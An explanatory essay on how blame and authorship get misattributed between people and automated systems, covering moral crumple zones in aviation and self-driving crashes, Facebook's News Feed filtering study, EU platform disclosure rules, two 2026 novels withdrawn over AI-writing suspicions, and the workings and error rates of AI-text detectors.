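# Misattributed authorship and misplaced blame between humans and algorithms

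## Who made it, who caused it and who is blamed

A bug in a hospital's scheduling program cancels an operation, and the program sends the patient a notice with the receptionist's name at the bottom. The patient complains about the receptionist, and the hospital apologises and reprimands her but doesn't fix the bug.

The patient and the hospital have both made a misattribution by blaming a person for what a machine did. Blaming a machine for what a person did is also misattribution, and so is giving credit to the wrong one. People made these errors about autopilots and nuclear plants decades ago, but there are more chances to make them now. Programs write letters, reviews and computer code that look like a person's work, and AI agents (AI systems that take actions, such as editing code or filling in web forms, with little step-by-step direction) often act through their users' accounts. When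 people get the maker wrong, someone can lose a job or a reputation. A faulty system can also go unrepaired because the people who could fix it never hear that it failed.

"Who did this?" runs together four questions, and in the hospital each has a different answer.

Authorship concerns who or what produced an output. The program produced the cancellation and the notice, regardless of the name at the bottom.

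Causal responsibility depends on how far a contribution brought about the outcome, and several parties usually share it. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) recommend a test from legal theory, under which something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The bug and the hospital's decision to let the program send notices that nobody checks both meet this test. The receptionist does not, since the notice would have gone out without her. Porter and colleagues use the test only to determine whether something is a cause, and deliberately leave aside which cause matters most.

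Blame is the judgment that someone is at fault for a bad outcome. On one account, a person deserves blame only if they helped cause the outcome, had a real chance to act otherwise, could have foreseen what would follow, and fell short of a duty or standard of care. People often blame others even when not all of these conditions are met. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) describes blame as a social process in which someone has a notion of what is normal and finds fault with some entity when events depart from it. For example, patients expect receptionists to manage appointments, so a cancelled appointment looks like the receptionist's failing.

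Accountability is the duty to answer for the outcome and repair it. Here the hospital is accountable, although it wrote nothing, and the program could not be. Porter and colleagues point out that no legal system treats an AI system as a legal person, so it cannot owe a duty or be liable for damages. They hold that it cannot be morally responsible either, because it cannot choose to act otherwise. Yet 36% of the 190 mock jurors in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave some of the fault to an AI system. When they learned that it could not legally bear any, they often moved that share to the user or the victim.

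Writers use different vocabulary. Porter and colleagues, who adapt a scheme from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, use "moral accountability" for something close to deserved blame. They reserve moral authorship for actors who act voluntarily, which would exclude the scheduling program. The plainer sense of authorship works better for tracing errors, because whether a person or a program wrote a letter is a question of fact, whatever one thinks about the moral standing of machines.

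### Four kinds of error

A mistake about authorship can run in either direction, and either credit or blame can follow it. The examples in the table are invented.

| | Credit | Blame |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine output taken for human** | A manager promotes an analyst for a report that a chatbot wrote. | A warehouse disciplines a packer for a parcel that the sorting software sent to the wrong city. |
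| **Human output taken for machine** | A customer praises an app's automatic translation, which a freelancer typed. | A bank's customer curses "the computer" for refusing a loan that a clerk refused. |

False accusations of using AI fit this table awkwardly. Suppose a pupil writes an essay alone, but a teacher decides that a chatbot wrote it. The teacher has mistaken human output for machine output, yet blames the pupil for cheating and doesn't blame the chatbot at all.

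Credit and blame are also asymmetric. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) reports an argument by Porsdam Mann and colleagues that a writer who uses AI help can fairly be blamed if the text is bad but doesn't earn equal praise if it is good. If that is right, the analyst has a weak claim to the promotion but would still have to answer for any mistakes in the report. Misplaced credit can also hide a fault, because customers who believe that the app does the translating won't ask why it can't translate.

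### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gives a name to the packer's predicament. A moral crumple zone is a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had only limited control over it. The term comes from cars, whose front ends crumple in a crash to absorb the impact and protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology's reputation, at the expense of the nearest human.

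Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Headlines blamed the operators, whose control room had given them misleading information about the cooling water. In 2009, Air France Flight 447 fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Iced-up speed sensors had made the autopilot disconnect, and the pilots then stalled the aircraft. American coverage centred on the pilots. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Attention soon moved to the safety driver, although the software had misclassified the pedestrian and Uber's system had disabled the car's own automatic braking.

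Elish's argument is about how the system divides the work and what then counts as a failure. She does not claim that these operators did nothing wrong, and the pilots of Flight 447 did pull the nose up when they needed to push it down. But under the certification rules, an autopilot is functioning correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. People are bad at taking over suddenly, especially after hours of watching a machine fly, and their skills fade when they seldom use them. If the handover goes wrong, the autopilot has still met its standard, so the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have malfunctioned.

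The nearest person is not always blamed. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the technicians could not see that the machine had malfunctioned, and that by the time the accidents became public, months of inquiry had already found the manufacturer at fault. The nearest person seems most likely to be blamed in the first days, when they are visible and the cause is not yet known.

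The Uber safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and, as Porter and colleagues note, carried criminal liability alone, despite well-documented engineering failures. In the Flight 447 case, by contrast, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter in May 2026 and held them "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash, according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). A lower court had acquitted both companies in 2023, finding mistakes but no proof that the mistakes caused the crash. The presiding judge on appeal said that the lower court had overlooked the causal chain within which the pilots acted.

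That is close to Elish's point, though "solely and entirely" goes further than she did, since she counted the pilots among the causes. The judgment may be overturned. Airbus (2026) objected that it contradicts the conclusions of the investigating judges who dismissed the case in 2019, and Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) reported that both companies would appeal. Analysts quoted in that article doubted that the ruling would change regulators' view of the crash, and the official accident report had focused mainly on the crew.

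Later writers have applied the term well beyond cockpits. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) uses it for AI products whose providers keep a "human in the loop" and disclaim downstream harms, so that liability shifts to users and contractors. In Elish's original sense, the one who takes the blame is always human, but others have reversed the roles. Hohenstein and Jung (2019), in *AI as a moral crumple zone*, found that when a chat with AI-suggested replies went badly, the AI absorbed blame that would otherwise have gone to the other person. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) also refers to the reversed sense when it warns that rules which treat AI agents as deciding or understanding let accountability shift to "a non-existent subject". By contrast, *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that people held a person more responsible when the teammate was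 an AI than when it was another human.

### Whom people call the author

People looking for someone to blame usually settle on someone. When the question is who wrote a computer-generated text, many decline to name anyone.

*Revisiting computer authorship* (Henrickson and Leppänen, 2026) compares two runs of the same online survey, one with 500 respondents in the winter of 2017/18 and one with 200 in the winter of 2024/25, after chatbots had become commonplace. Respondents read a 243-word news item about Finnish municipal elections with only the name "Valtteri" in the byline, and said four times who its author was. The first time, they had only the byline. Before the second, they learned that Valtteri was a bot and that someone called John Smith had translated the party names into English. Before the third, they learned that a research team called Immersive Automation had built the bot, and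 before the fourth, that various organisations had funded the team.

With only the byline to go on, about half named Valtteri in both years. Their answers once they knew who had built the bot were these:

| Who is the author? | 2017/18 | 2024/25 |
|---|---|---|
| Valtteri, the bot | 37.2% | 35% |
| Not possible to say | 27.4% | 38% |
| The research team | 17.8% | 7% |
| Other | 16% | 16.5% |
| John Smith, the translator | 1.6% | 3.5% |

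The share of respondents who chose the bot held steady, while the share who chose the people who made it fell by more than half. Hardly anyone chose the funders in the last round. One respondent explained that nobody credits Bic as the author when someone writes with a pen, and another that parents do not become authors when their children write. Many of those who picked "other" wanted a combination, most often the bot and the translator.

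The respondents were far from typical. Henrickson and Leppänen recruited them by word of mouth, social media and professional mailing lists, and the survey's title stated that the text was computer-generated. In the later run, 84% held a master's degree or a doctorate, compared with 67% in the earlier one. Highly educated people were more likely to answer that nobody could assign authorship, so the changed mix may explain part of the rise in that answer, but it cannot explain all of it. In the final round, the share rose from 30.4% to 38.7% among people with higher degrees and from 25% to 34.4% among everyone else, though the later run had only 32 people without such degrees.

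Henrickson and Leppänen found that respondents still cared who was responsible for the text's accuracy, even when they divided authorship among several parties or refused to assign it. But far fewer of them considered the builders, who can fix the bot, to be the text's authors.

### The correction loop

The path from a fault, through a report and a diagnosis, to a repair of the system that caused it is the correction loop. Somebody has to notice the fault and report it, and whoever receives the report has to trace it to the system. A simple formula shows how much can get lost on the way:

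**Faults that reach the repairers = N × r × (1 − m)**

N is the number of faults, r the share of them that someone reports, and m the share of reported faults that the recipients wrongly blame on people. Suppose, for illustration, that N is 1,000, r is 0.3 and m is 0.8. People report 300 faults, the recipients wrongly blame a person for 240 of them, and the other 60 reach the repairers. Doubling r to 0.6 would raise that number to 120, while halving m to 0.4 would raise it to 180. Asking staff for more reports therefore achieves little if the recipients keep blaming the staff.

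The value of r also changes. An employee who is blamed for a discrepancy they reported will probably keep quiet next time, and so will the colleagues who watched. If r drops to 0.1 while m stays at 0.8, only 20 faults reach the repairers, and the fall from 60 looks to them like an improvement in the software. Some people will keep quiet even without a reprimand. Elish warns that people who believe they are at fault may not use their legal rights, and the same belief would keep them from reporting anything.

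A repairer needs only one good report of a bug, so repeated occurrences can make up for misattribution if each report is judged on its own merits. With r at 0.3 and m at 0.8, each occurrence has a 6% chance of reaching the repairers, so the bug must occur twelve times before they are more likely than not to know about it, compared with twice if there were no misattribution. But reports often aren't judged on their own merits. An organisation that presumes its software is sound will dismiss the hundredth report on the same grounds as the first, as the British Post Office did for years with branch managers whose accounts its Horizon system had got wrong.

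Reducing m requires a diagnosis, but people who work in safety are wary of talking about causes. Porter and colleagues cite guidance from NHS England, which runs the public health service there, advising investigators of patient-safety incidents not to use the word "cause" because it is strongly associated with blame and liability. The advice makes sense as a way to protect r, since staff who do not fear blame are more willing to talk. But it would do harm if investigators also became reluctant to trace causes. Porter and colleagues would rather keep the word and insist that causing an outcome is necessary for being at fault but never sufficient.

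The loop can also fail earlier, when nobody suspects that a machine was involved. A patient who thinks a receptionist decided to cancel the operation, and is too polite to complain, won't report a problem.

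## Hidden posts blamed on friends: Facebook's News Feed

Facebook's News Feed is the list of posts at the centre of each user's home page. By 2014 a ranking algorithm was choosing those posts from everything the user's friends and followed pages had shared, and it left out the rest without telling the user. People who don't know the algorithm exists can't report it for hiding a post, so correction can't begin. But they do notice when they never hear from a friend, and they look for a reason.

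In *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015) studied how people explained posts missing from their News Feeds. They recruited 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, using quotas to roughly match the US population on gender, age, ethnicity and socioeconomic status. Twenty-one worked or studied at the University of Illinois, and all but one of the 40 used Facebook at least daily.

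The researchers first asked each participant whether a public story posted by a hypothetical friend, Sarah, would appear in their News Feed. Twenty-five of the 40 (62.5%) did not know that Facebook filtered the feed and expected to find the story there. At first, they blamed themselves rather than their friends for posts they missed, thinking they had scrolled too fast or hadn't visited often enough.

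Most of the 15 who knew about the filter had worked it out. Twelve had noticed that they saw far more of some friends than of others, and seven reasoned that with so much material on Facebook, something had to be sorting it. The 15 opened Facebook 27 times a day on average, against seven for the other participants, and all had tried to adjust the feed's settings. They included all seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group, and so could see how many people each of its posts reached. But awareness had no noticeable link with how long someone had been a member, how many friends they had, or what share of their friends' posts they saw.

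### What FeedVis showed

The team built FeedVis, an application that collected up to a week of posts from each participant's friends and showed them in two columns. The left column held everything the friends had posted, and the right column held only what had appeared in the News Feed. Posts that had appeared were blue in both columns, so the hidden ones stood out in white. Another view grouped friends by the share of their posts that appeared in the feed: "rarely shown" friends had at most 10%, "sometimes shown" friends about half, and "mostly shown" friends at least 90%.

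Eleven of the 25 unaware participants learned they had been wrong about particular friends. Seven had assumed that friends who never appeared in the feed did not post. A few thought friends had left Facebook, including one who knew of a friend's family troubles and assumed the friend had deactivated her account. Others believed friends had deliberately hidden posts from them because they weren't close. The paper's title comes from a woman who had never seen a certain friend post anything and had concluded that the two of them weren't close.

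According to the abstract, participants "often" attributed missing posts to their friends' decisions to exclude them. The results are less dramatic. Eslami and colleagues don't report how many participants felt excluded, and someone who wrongly thinks a friend is quiet has misjudged the friend but hardly blamed them.

FeedVis also let participants rearrange what they saw. On average they moved 43% of their friends to a different visibility category, but when they judged ten shown and ten hidden posts, they moved only 17% of the posts. The two tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but the gap makes sense because many of the hidden posts were birthday messages and other exchanges between friends that the participant didn't want to read. A filter can sort most posts correctly and still show too little of one person by repeatedly leaving out their posts. Participants were most upset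 when close friends and family were missing. By the end, though, 21 of the 40 participants had come to appreciate the filter.

Two to six months later the researchers emailed everyone, and 30 replied. Twenty-one had begun to influence what the feed showed. Thirteen were using its settings for the first time, mostly to sort posts by date, and ten had changed how they dealt with friends on the site, for example by visiting a friend's page to make that person reappear in the feed. Satisfaction with the feed had held steady or risen for 24 and fallen for six. The woman in the title had stopped using Facebook because she felt it had lied to her.

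Another participant now felt "less snubbed" when a post got little response, knowing that not everyone would have seen it. That may be correct, but FeedVis showed participants which posts Facebook hid from them, not who had seen their own posts. Some of the friends who didn't respond may have read the post and ignored it, so people who know about a filter can also blame it for what a friend did.

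### From a missing post to a cooler friendship

In the feed, a post that the ranking hides looks the same as a post that the friend never wrote. Most users in the study did not know about the ranking, but they knew that friends go quiet or drift away, so they explained the missing posts in social terms. Anything they did in response was directed at the friend and did not change the system. Hidden posts could also keep users from acting. After finding one, a participant said that the friend who wrote it needed support and that they would have offered some if they had seen it.

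Users can also wrongly blame friends when the feed shows too many of their posts. Eslami and colleagues cite earlier research in which users blocked new mothers for posting too many baby pictures, although the pictures were so prominent because they were popular with other users.

If users blame a friend for missing posts and interact with that friend less, the filter may also hide more of the friend's posts. This is an inference, since the study did not follow any pair of friends over time, but most participants who knew about the filter had noticed that visiting a friend's page, or liking and commenting on their posts, often brought more posts from that friend.

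Suppose Ana posts 20 times a month, and the ranking shows Ben twice as many of her posts as he liked the month before. He sees ten and likes half of them, so he sees ten the next month too. Then an engineer adjusts a setting, and for one month Ben sees only four. If he still likes half of what he sees, he will keep seeing four a month, even though neither feels differently about the other. If he instead decides that Ana has lost interest in him and likes only a quarter of her posts, he will see two the next month, then one, then one every other month. Ana gets fewer likes from Ben and may draw the same conclusion about him.

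Facebook's ranking used close to 100,000 factors at the time, so the real feed may not have behaved this way. A ranking that sometimes showed posts from a hidden friend could also escape the spiral. But where a spiral does occur, it will be hidden in the usage data. An engineer who checked would find that Ben hardly ever likes Ana's posts, and could reasonably conclude that hiding them was correct.

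Some newer evidence suggests that people aim their response at whatever they hold responsible. In June 2026 the Chinese social media app Xiaohongshu launched a World Cup channel, and users argued about an apparent influx of men. *Making Sense of Audience Change* (Zhou and Zhou, 2026) analysed 262 comments from eight of these discussions, 70 of which contained both an explanation and a response that could be classified. Of the 41 comments that blamed the recommendation algorithm, 38 favoured technical means, such as clicking "not interested" or relying on a personalised feed to keep unwanted posts away. Of the 23 that blamed the new users or the community, only two favoured technical means, while 12 favoured confronting people, blocking or reporting them, or keeping them out, and six favoured accommodating newcomers or teaching them the community's norms.

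As Zhou and Zhou point out, this does not show that the explanation came first, because someone who already wants to block people may look for people to blame. The coding may also explain part of the link, since a complaint about the "not interested" button easily counts both as blaming the algorithm and as a technical response. Identifying the right cause doesn't always solve the problem, either. One user reported clicking "not interested" at least fifty times and still getting World Cup posts.

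### Do people know about ranking now?

The study's sample of forty people around one university town is too limited to establish how common these errors were in 2015 or are now. The study also had no control group and relied on participants' own accounts of how their behaviour had changed. The feed that FeedVis examined drew on friends and followed pages, whereas all mainstream platforms now use algorithms to display recommended content, which probably makes an absent friend harder to notice.

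Larger surveys from a few years later suggest that awareness was patchy rather than rare. *As Facebook Explains Itself to Congress* (Meyer, 2018) reports a 2018 Pew Research Center survey in which 53% of American adults on Facebook said they did not understand well why certain posts appeared in their feed. Tameez (2021) describes an August 2020 survey of 1,010 American adults in which 58% knew that an algorithm makes decisions about stories. The surveys asked different questions, so they can't establish a trend.

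Young people now seem fairly aware of feed algorithms. *When knowing more means doing less* (Chung, 2025) surveyed 348 Americans aged 18 to 25, whose awareness and knowledge of algorithms averaged 3.99 on a five-point scale. Heavier users scored lower, the reverse of the pattern in Champaign. Chung suggests that people who grew up with these feeds may take them for granted. Cybersmile ran a survey in 2026 for a campaign against unwanted content in feeds. It found that 73% of respondents knew that watching or interacting with certain content changes what they see, and 50% had taken action to change their feed after seeing harmful or unwanted content.

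But people who know that an algorithm ranks the feed may still not know what it did with a particular post. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, showed 1,250 people a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, without saying which. The participants then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. They were right 85% of the time when the algorithm followed a single familiar idea, such as most likes or most recent, in much the way a person would. For the other algorithms they were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance. When the ranking ignored likes, views and other engagement, 44% of participants wrongly believed that engagement played a part.

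Popowski and colleagues did not test personalised feeds, and their participants had minutes rather than months to learn. They expect many real rankings to be hard to predict too, because those rankings combine many signals. A user who blames "the algorithm" for a missing post may therefore be right that it hid the post but wrong about why, which limits how much the complaint helps whoever has to fix the problem.

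Awareness of algorithms does not reliably lead people to file reports, either. In Chung's survey, people who knew more about algorithms were less inclined to act against misinformation, including by reporting it to the platform. Chung suggests they are cynical about whether individual action changes anything, but the survey did not measure cynicism and cannot show cause and effect.

### What the EU makes platforms disclose

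The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, has separate rules for ranking and for removal. Article 27 of the final text, published by the Council of the European Union, requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. They must give the most significant criteria, the reasons for their relative importance, and any options users have to change the parameters. If there are several options, users must be able to switch between them at any time, directly from the part of the site where the ranking appears. The law firm Freshfields notes that platforms need not give information on every parameter.

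Under Article 17, a platform that restricts content or an account must send the affected user a statement of reasons. According to *Record Sufficiency* (2026), the statement must give the facts, the legal or contractual ground, the options for redress and whether the platform used automated means. *Automated Transparency* (2024) explains that automated means include software that detects the content as well as software that makes the decision, and that the duty applies to demoting a post as well as removing it. The platform must also submit the statement, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission.

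In practice, the statements give little detail. The law requires them to be as precise and specific as reasonably possible, but *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) observes that the law sets no benchmark for this. Most statements that platforms submit to the database cite only a violation of the terms and conditions. A user can therefore learn that software took part in a decision without learning what it got wrong.

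Neither article would help Ben much. Under Article 27, Facebook's terms and conditions would explain in general why it suggests posts, but would tell him nothing about Ana. Article 17 protects the person who posted, so if Facebook demoted Ana's posts for breaking a rule, it would have to tell her but would not have to tell him. If her posts ranked low only because Ben seemed uninterested, nobody would have accused her of breaking a rule, and Facebook would apparently not have to send either of them a statement.

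None of these studies tested whether people who receive such disclosures then attribute decisions correctly. The closest evidence is discouraging. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) reports that early explanations of Facebook's News Feed had limited benefits, partly because they were too generic or not relevant enough to the individual user. It also cites a survey in which 44% of YouTube users did not know that the "Not interested" button was meant to influence their recommendations.

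Some platforms now attach a short explanation to individual posts. For *Exploring social media users' experiences with algorithmic transparency cues*, Oeldorf-Hirsch, Romann and colleagues (2025) collected screenshots and descriptions of these explanations from 515 American users. Most of the explanations referred to the user's own behaviour, the behaviour of people in their network, or sponsorship. But a platform can only attach these explanations to posts that it shows. FeedVis changed what participants believed about their friends by showing them their friends' hidden posts, and the Digital Services Act's rules on ranking and removal don't require any platform to do that.

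## Authors accused of using AI: two novels withdrawn in 2026

Two book deals collapsed in 2026 over suspicions that a chatbot had written the novels. Both authors deny having used AI to write their books, and the public evidence doesn't settle either case. Readers with such suspicions usually have only the novel to examine, whereas FeedVis could show what had happened to a missing post because Facebook still held it.

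### Mia Ballard's *Shy Girl*

In February 2025, Mia Ballard self-published *Shy Girl*, a horror novel about a woman whose captor makes her live as his pet. Hachette, one of the largest publishers in the United States, then bought it. Its British imprint Wildfire released the book that November, and its American imprint Orbit planned an edition for spring 2026. According to the New Statesman (2026), editors at both imprints saw the book and did not act on any concerns about it.

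Readers had been complaining for months. The word "sharp" appears more than 180 times in the novel. One early reviewer first took the disorganised prose for a deliberate sign that the heroine was losing her mind, then wondered whether AI had written all of it. Schaub, in *Publisher Pulls Book Following AI Allegations*, quotes a Reddit user who claimed to have read hundreds of thousands of words of ChatGPT's fiction and to recognise every tic, but who conceded that Ballard might have copied the style.

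In March 2026 the New York Times took its own evidence to Hachette. Max Spero, the founder of Pangram, had run the book through the company's AI detector, which estimates from a text alone whether a machine wrote it. The detector attributed 78% of the text to AI, according to The Week's *Shy Girl and the ‘uncertain new era’ of AI books*. The Times also ran several detection tools and found patterns typical of AI text, such as gaps in logic and too many melodramatic adjectives.

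Hachette cancelled the American edition of *Shy Girl* a day after the newspaper presented its evidence, and said it had first carried out a thorough review (The Washington Times, 2026). It also stopped selling the British edition. In *Hachette Cancels ‘Shy Girl’ For Being AI Generated*, Somers (2026) adds that, according to Hachette, Orbit made the decision before the article came out.

Ballard says the writing was her own and that somebody who edited the book used AI without telling her. Publishers Weekly's *While AI Discourse Rages, Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers* (2026) describes this person as a friend, while Schaub says Ballard hired an editor to revise the self-published manuscript, though the person could have been both. Ballard told the New York Times that her name was ruined "for something I didn't even personally do" and that she was pursuing legal action.

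Pangram's 78% figure can't settle the dispute between Ballard and her accusers, because a detector examines only the text and would return the same result whether Ballard or her editor had pasted the words in. If her account is right, her accusers were correct that AI was used but blamed the wrong person.

Hachette may have had grounds to cancel the book even if Ballard's account is true, because it requires original work and asks authors to disclose any use of AI. But the public tends to treat a cancellation as a finding about who wrote the book. The headline on Somers's article gives AI authorship as the reason for the cancellation, although the article puts the newspaper's "evidence" in quotation marks. In Publishers Weekly, the industry consultant Thad McIlroy objected that Ballard had no chance to defend herself in public. He also found it hard to believe that nobody connected with the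 book at Hachette knew about the online discussions, since online chatter is the main reason publishers buy self-published books. If McIlroy is right, Hachette had a warning it could have acted on before publishing, yet most of the blame has gone to Ballard.

### Jerry Falade's *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*

Jerry Falade was a doctoral student at Southern Methodist University in Texas when Minotaur, an imprint of Macmillan, beat 13 other publishers to the rights to his first crime novel. The offer, which also covered a second book, was reportedly between two and four million dollars. In July 2026, his agents withdrew the novel.

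An editor at another publisher had raised concerns about AI while the book was still out for bids. KERA's *SMU student loses book deal worth over $2 million* (2026) reports that Falade's agent, Marc Gerald, told the trade magazine The Bookseller that Falade then gave conflicting answers. In an email to publishers, quoted in Plagiarism Today's *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations* (2026), the agents said they had trusted his assurance that he had not used AI to write or edit the book, but were "no longer able to authenticate how the manuscript fully evolved". They did not say in the email that AI had written the book.

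Falade says nobody asked him about AI and he never agreed to let anyone run the book through a detector. He told The Bookseller he worried that faulty detection software was behind the decision, which Gerald denied. Falade told the Wall Street Journal that he had used AI to research parts of the book but not to write it. Falade, who is Black, believes his race contributed to the scrutiny. He has hired a lawyer and still intends to publish.

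The two sides contradict each other on whether the agents asked about AI, but they may disagree less about what the writer did. Both could be honest if a writer who used a chatbot only for research said he hadn't used AI to write, and an agent who heard "no AI" in the spring and "some research" in the summer called the answers conflicting. This is a guess, and there is no public record of the conversations to check it against.

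Plagiarism Today finds it telling that the agents pulled the book, since doing so meant giving up a commission of at least $300,000. That is good evidence that their doubts were sincere but weaker evidence that they were correct, because an agent who sells publishers a machine-written novel may struggle to sell them another book.

Publishers also have a legal reason to act on doubt alone. KERA cites a 2025 report from the US Copyright Office, according to which AI-generated material gets copyright only if a human contributed enough of the expression. Writing a prompt does not count as such a contribution. Minotaur could have paid millions for chapters that anyone was free to copy. Readers' reactions matter too, since people tend to rate a work lower when it is labeled as AI-generated.

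Still, an accusation does not always end a publishing deal. Tuhin Chakrabarty, a computer scientist, studied thousands of self-published titles on Amazon and estimated that AI may have generated 60% of a novel by an author called Wolfe, who had a seven-figure contract with Simon & Schuster. The publisher has stood by Wolfe, according to Self-Publishing Advice.

### How a detector works

The first detectors measured how predictable a text was. A language model reads the text word by word and, before each word, assigns a probability to every word that might come next. If the words that actually come next had probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then:

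**Perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/pₙ)^(1/n)**

If the model gives each word a one-in-twenty chance, the perplexity is 20. Chatbots mostly choose likely words, so their text usually has low perplexity, and detectors treat a low score as a sign of AI. Early versions of GPTZero, a detector launched in January 2023, also measured how much perplexity varied from sentence to sentence, because people tend to mix plain sentences with surprising ones. *DetectGPT* (Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) refined the idea by checking whether small changes made a passage less probable. A chatbot's wording tends to be near a peak of probability, so almost any change makes it less probable, whereas changing a person's wording can make it more or less probable.

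The weakness of all these methods is that people also write predictably. A form letter has low perplexity, and so does a famous document that appears many times in the model's training data.

Most commercial detectors now rely on trained classifiers. The developer collects texts of known origin and trains a neural network to give high scores to the AI texts and low scores to the human ones. The *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes how the company builds its training set. For each human text, a chatbot writes a "mirror" on the same subject and of similar length, so that the network learns differences in style rather than topic. The developers then look for human texts that the classifier wrongly flags, have a chatbot write mirrors of those too, and retrain the classifier.

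A detector gives each text a score, and someone chooses the threshold above which a text is flagged. Raising the threshold means fewer human writers are wrongly flagged, but more AI text is missed. If a detector scores a long document in sections and reports the share it flags, a result of 78% for a novel means that it flagged 78% of the text, not that there is a 78% chance AI was involved.

Classifiers also go out of date. In January 2023, OpenAI released one that, in its own tests, caught only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written text. OpenAI withdrew the tool six months later because of its low accuracy.

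### Error rates by detector and length

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, tested three commercial detectors and RoBERTa, an older open-source one. The test used 1,992 human passages, all written before 2020 to rule out chatbot authorship, and a matching set from each of four AI models. The false positive rate is the share of human passages that a detector wrongly flagged as AI, and the miss rate is the share of AI passages that it failed to flag. Ranges for the miss rate run from the AI model that was easiest to detect to the one that was hardest.

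| Detector | Error | Novel excerpts (about 970 words) | News (about 460 words) | Amazon reviews (about 80 words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | False positives | 0% | 0.08% | 0.5% |
| | Misses | 0% | 0–0.3% | 0–0.5% |
| Originality.AI | False positives | 0.25% | 0.26% | 1.7% |
| | Misses | 0–0.6% | 0–1.0% | 0–1.6% |
| GPTZero | False positives | 0.45% | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| | Misses | 0–3.2% | 0–1.7% | 0.5–5.0% |
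| RoBERTa | False positives | 53% | 78% | 31% |
| | Misses | 3–22% | 6–14% | 26–51% |

Shorter texts contain less evidence for a detector to use. On passages of under 50 words, Pangram wrongly flagged up to 2.5% of human texts and GPTZero up to 3.3%, depending on the genre. Originality.AI returned no score for some of these passages, so Jabarian and Imas left it out of that test. GPTZero missed 44% of the very short news items by one model, though there were probably only nine of them, judging by the fractions.

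The RoBERTa detector was trained on the output of GPT-2, a model from 2019, and its results show how badly an old detector can fail. Anyone who uses a free tool without checking its training data could wrongly accuse half the novelists they test.

The commercial detectors' results are impressive, but an editor shouldn't expect to match them, because Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each detector and genre using the same passages on which they then measured the errors. For novels, they flagged any passage that Originality.AI scored above 0.0032 on a scale from 0 to 1. At a more natural threshold of 0.5, Originality.AI missed 37% of all the passages by Claude Opus 4, the model it detected least reliably. When Jabarian and Imas capped the false positive rate at 0.5%, GPTZero could meet the limit only by flagging nothing. Pangram missed less than 0.4% of each model's passages under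 the same limit.

The novels were also an easy test in one respect. They came from Project Gutenberg, an online library mostly of books old enough to be out of copyright, and some excerpts had no full stops. Telling a Victorian novelist from a 2025 chatbot is probably easier than telling one contemporary horror writer from another who had a chatbot's help. Every passage in the test was also wholly human or wholly AI, whereas the dispute over *Shy Girl* concerns a possible mixture.

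People can try to hide their use of AI with a "humanizer", a program that rewrites text to look less like AI. After one humanizer rewrote AI-generated passages, GPTZero missed 26% to 77% of them, Originality.AI missed 2% to 21%, and Pangram missed at most 5%. A weak detector can therefore catch someone who used a chatbot openly and carelessly but clear someone who concealed it.

### Writers working in a second language

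The best-known evidence that detectors are unfair is from the perplexity era. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the essays as AI-written, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. The same detectors made few mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders.

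Writers with a smaller vocabulary choose more predictable words, which lowers perplexity. To test this explanation, Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite the TOEFL essays with a richer vocabulary, and the detectors' average false positive rate fell to about 12%.

Newer classifiers seem to have greatly reduced this bias. Emi and Spero report that Pangram shows no bias against non-native writers, but they work for the company, and Jabarian and Imas do not give separate results for this group. The 61% figure describes seven tools from early 2023, so it isn't a general error rate for detectors.

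Even a perfect detector would leave another problem. Someone who drafts a text in imperfect English and asks a chatbot to rephrase it has produced the argument but not all of the wording. Jabarian and Imas point out that institutions may well want to treat such a text differently from one that a chatbot wrote entirely, and that detectors cannot yet reliably identify the stage at which AI was used.

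### How often a flag is right

The share of accusations that are correct depends on how common AI writing is among the texts being tested, so a false positive rate of 1% does not mean that 99% of accusations are correct.

Suppose a publisher runs 1,000 manuscripts through a detector that flags 95% of AI-written texts and 1% of human-written ones. If 10% of the manuscripts are AI-written, the detector flags 95 of those 100 and 9 of the 900 human-written ones, so about 91% of its flags are correct. If only 1% are AI-written, it flags an average of 9.5 of those 10 and 9.9 of the 990 human-written ones, so only about 49% of its flags are correct. The share falls because there are fewer AI-written manuscripts to flag, even though the detector's error rates are the same.

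The same calculation with the error rates that Jabarian and Imas measured, using Claude Opus 4 for the misses, gives these shares of correct flags:

| Detector | Novel excerpts, 10% AI | Novel excerpts, 1% AI | Amazon reviews, 10% AI | Amazon reviews, 1% AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 100% | 100% | 96% | 67% |
| Originality.AI | 98% | 80% | 87% | 37% |
| GPTZero | 96% | 68% | 82% | 29% |

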